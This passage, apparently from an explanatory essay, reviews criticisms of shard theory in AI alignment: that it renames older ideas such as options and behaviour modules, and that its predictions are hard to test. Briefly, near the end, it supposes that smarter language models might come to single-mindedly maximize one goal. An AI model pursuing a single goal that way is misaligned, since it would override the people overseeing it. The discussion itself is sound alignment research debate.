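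The continuous view still rules out some results. If the ten shares had been spread evenly from 5 to 95 percent, there would have been no dense regions, and so no distinct shards of this kind. If all the shares had been close to either 0 or 100 percent, an ordinary list of modules would have been enough. But the shares measure only where the circuits came from. Two circuits with the same history could do unrelated things, so an experimenter would also have to disable them and see what changed.

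### Old ideas under a new name

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on Pope and Turner's essay that most of shard theory's claims were at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true ones were original. Kulveit traced them mainly to research on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a system for predicting its inputs, and to models of the mind as a group of agents. Kulveit considered the new claims mostly confused.

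Kulveit also thought the new vocabulary made existing research harder for alignment researchers to find and shard theory harder for people from other fields to contribute to. The community might encourage this renaming, because reinventing an idea under a new name can earn more credit than pointing to earlier work. Kulveit had earlier written that shards seemed basically the same as the "agenty subparts" in one of Kulveit's own essays.

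A commenter on *an ml interpretation of shard theory* suggested that much of the theory reinvented behaviorism, the school of psychology that explains behavior by conditioning, except that people were now building agents for which it was true. The reply was that behaviorism is wrong and differs importantly from shard theory. One clear difference is that shard theory makes claims about computations inside the agent, while behaviorism concentrates on outward behavior.

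Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, complained that shard theory mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that a network is a set of heuristics. Ngo was more interested in how simple heuristics combine into a hierarchy whose higher levels are increasingly goal-directed, an idea that goes back at least to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. Turner replied that the usual assumption suggests a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory is about how interlocking heuristics gradually build up intelligence. Options could give "hierarchy" a more precise meaning here, because an option can call other options.

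Schaeffer makes a similar complaint about options in *Options (Sutton, Precup, Singh)*, calling the 1999 paper something of a letdown because it introduces a new mathematical object and then mostly shows that the object causes no problems, without adding conceptual insight. But the definition was exact enough for other researchers to prove theorems about options, build agents with them, and find out when options failed. Shard theory's vocabulary has not yet been as useful for this kind of work.

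The best reply to the charge that "shard" just renames older terms is that those terms belong to a different kind of project. Options and behavior modules are design tools, which can be useful or useless but not true or false. Klissarov and colleagues, for example, describe hierarchical reinforcement learning as a promising way to build agents that can explore, plan and learn in complex environments. Udell's *Shard Theory*, by contrast, describes a research program for explaining how an agent's reinforcement schedule relates to the values it learns. The program is meant to predict which influences training will produce and what they will be about.

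Suppose every charger in training stands under a blue lamp. An engineer who builds a charging option chooses whether its subgoal is the charger or the lamp. In an undivided network nobody makes this choice, and shard theory is supposed to help predict whether the robot will end up seeking chargers, lamps or both. If it could do this reliably, the concept of a shard would add something to the concept of an option.

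So far the theory's predictions are rarely that specific. Asked how to test it, one of the essay's authors wrote that it doesn't rule out large ranges of values, because different reinforcement histories can produce many different sets of shards. The author thought the best way to refute the theory was through its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't use reinforcement learning. But in an artificial network, experimenters know the whole training history, so they can ask for a prediction about that history. Turner recorded predictions before the maze experiments and found the theory very helpful in choosing what to try, but had not yet worked out how much of the project's success to credit to it.

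The reply also doesn't address Kulveit's practical complaint. Research on options includes findings about how training affects an agent's parts, such as that options tend to collapse under task reward. Someone who searched only for "shards" would miss these findings, which bear directly on whether reward produces separate influences.

Turner has written about getting stuck and burning out before getting past the introductory material. One reason was that people who didn't seem to understand the ideas said everyone already knew them. Turner switched to experiments, but had also been working on pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for how an agent made of shards might plan and reflect.

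What shard theory covers was still unsettled in March 2026. That month, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* started from Chan's list of the theory's main claims and asked whether the reasoning that language models now write out could help test them. One participant in the discussion thought the theory described current language models fairly well but allowed that smarter ones might come to maximize a single goal. The person who started the discussion wondered whether the theory was meant to hold even after the most agentic shards had taken control.

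The candidate definitions suggest that a shard that was active in every context and won every conflict would be an option that can start anywhere and never stops. Any policy fits that description, so calling the agent's goal a shard would add only the claim that it grew out of one kind of reinforcement and displaced other shards. Checking this claim would require a record of the agent's training as well as its finished network.
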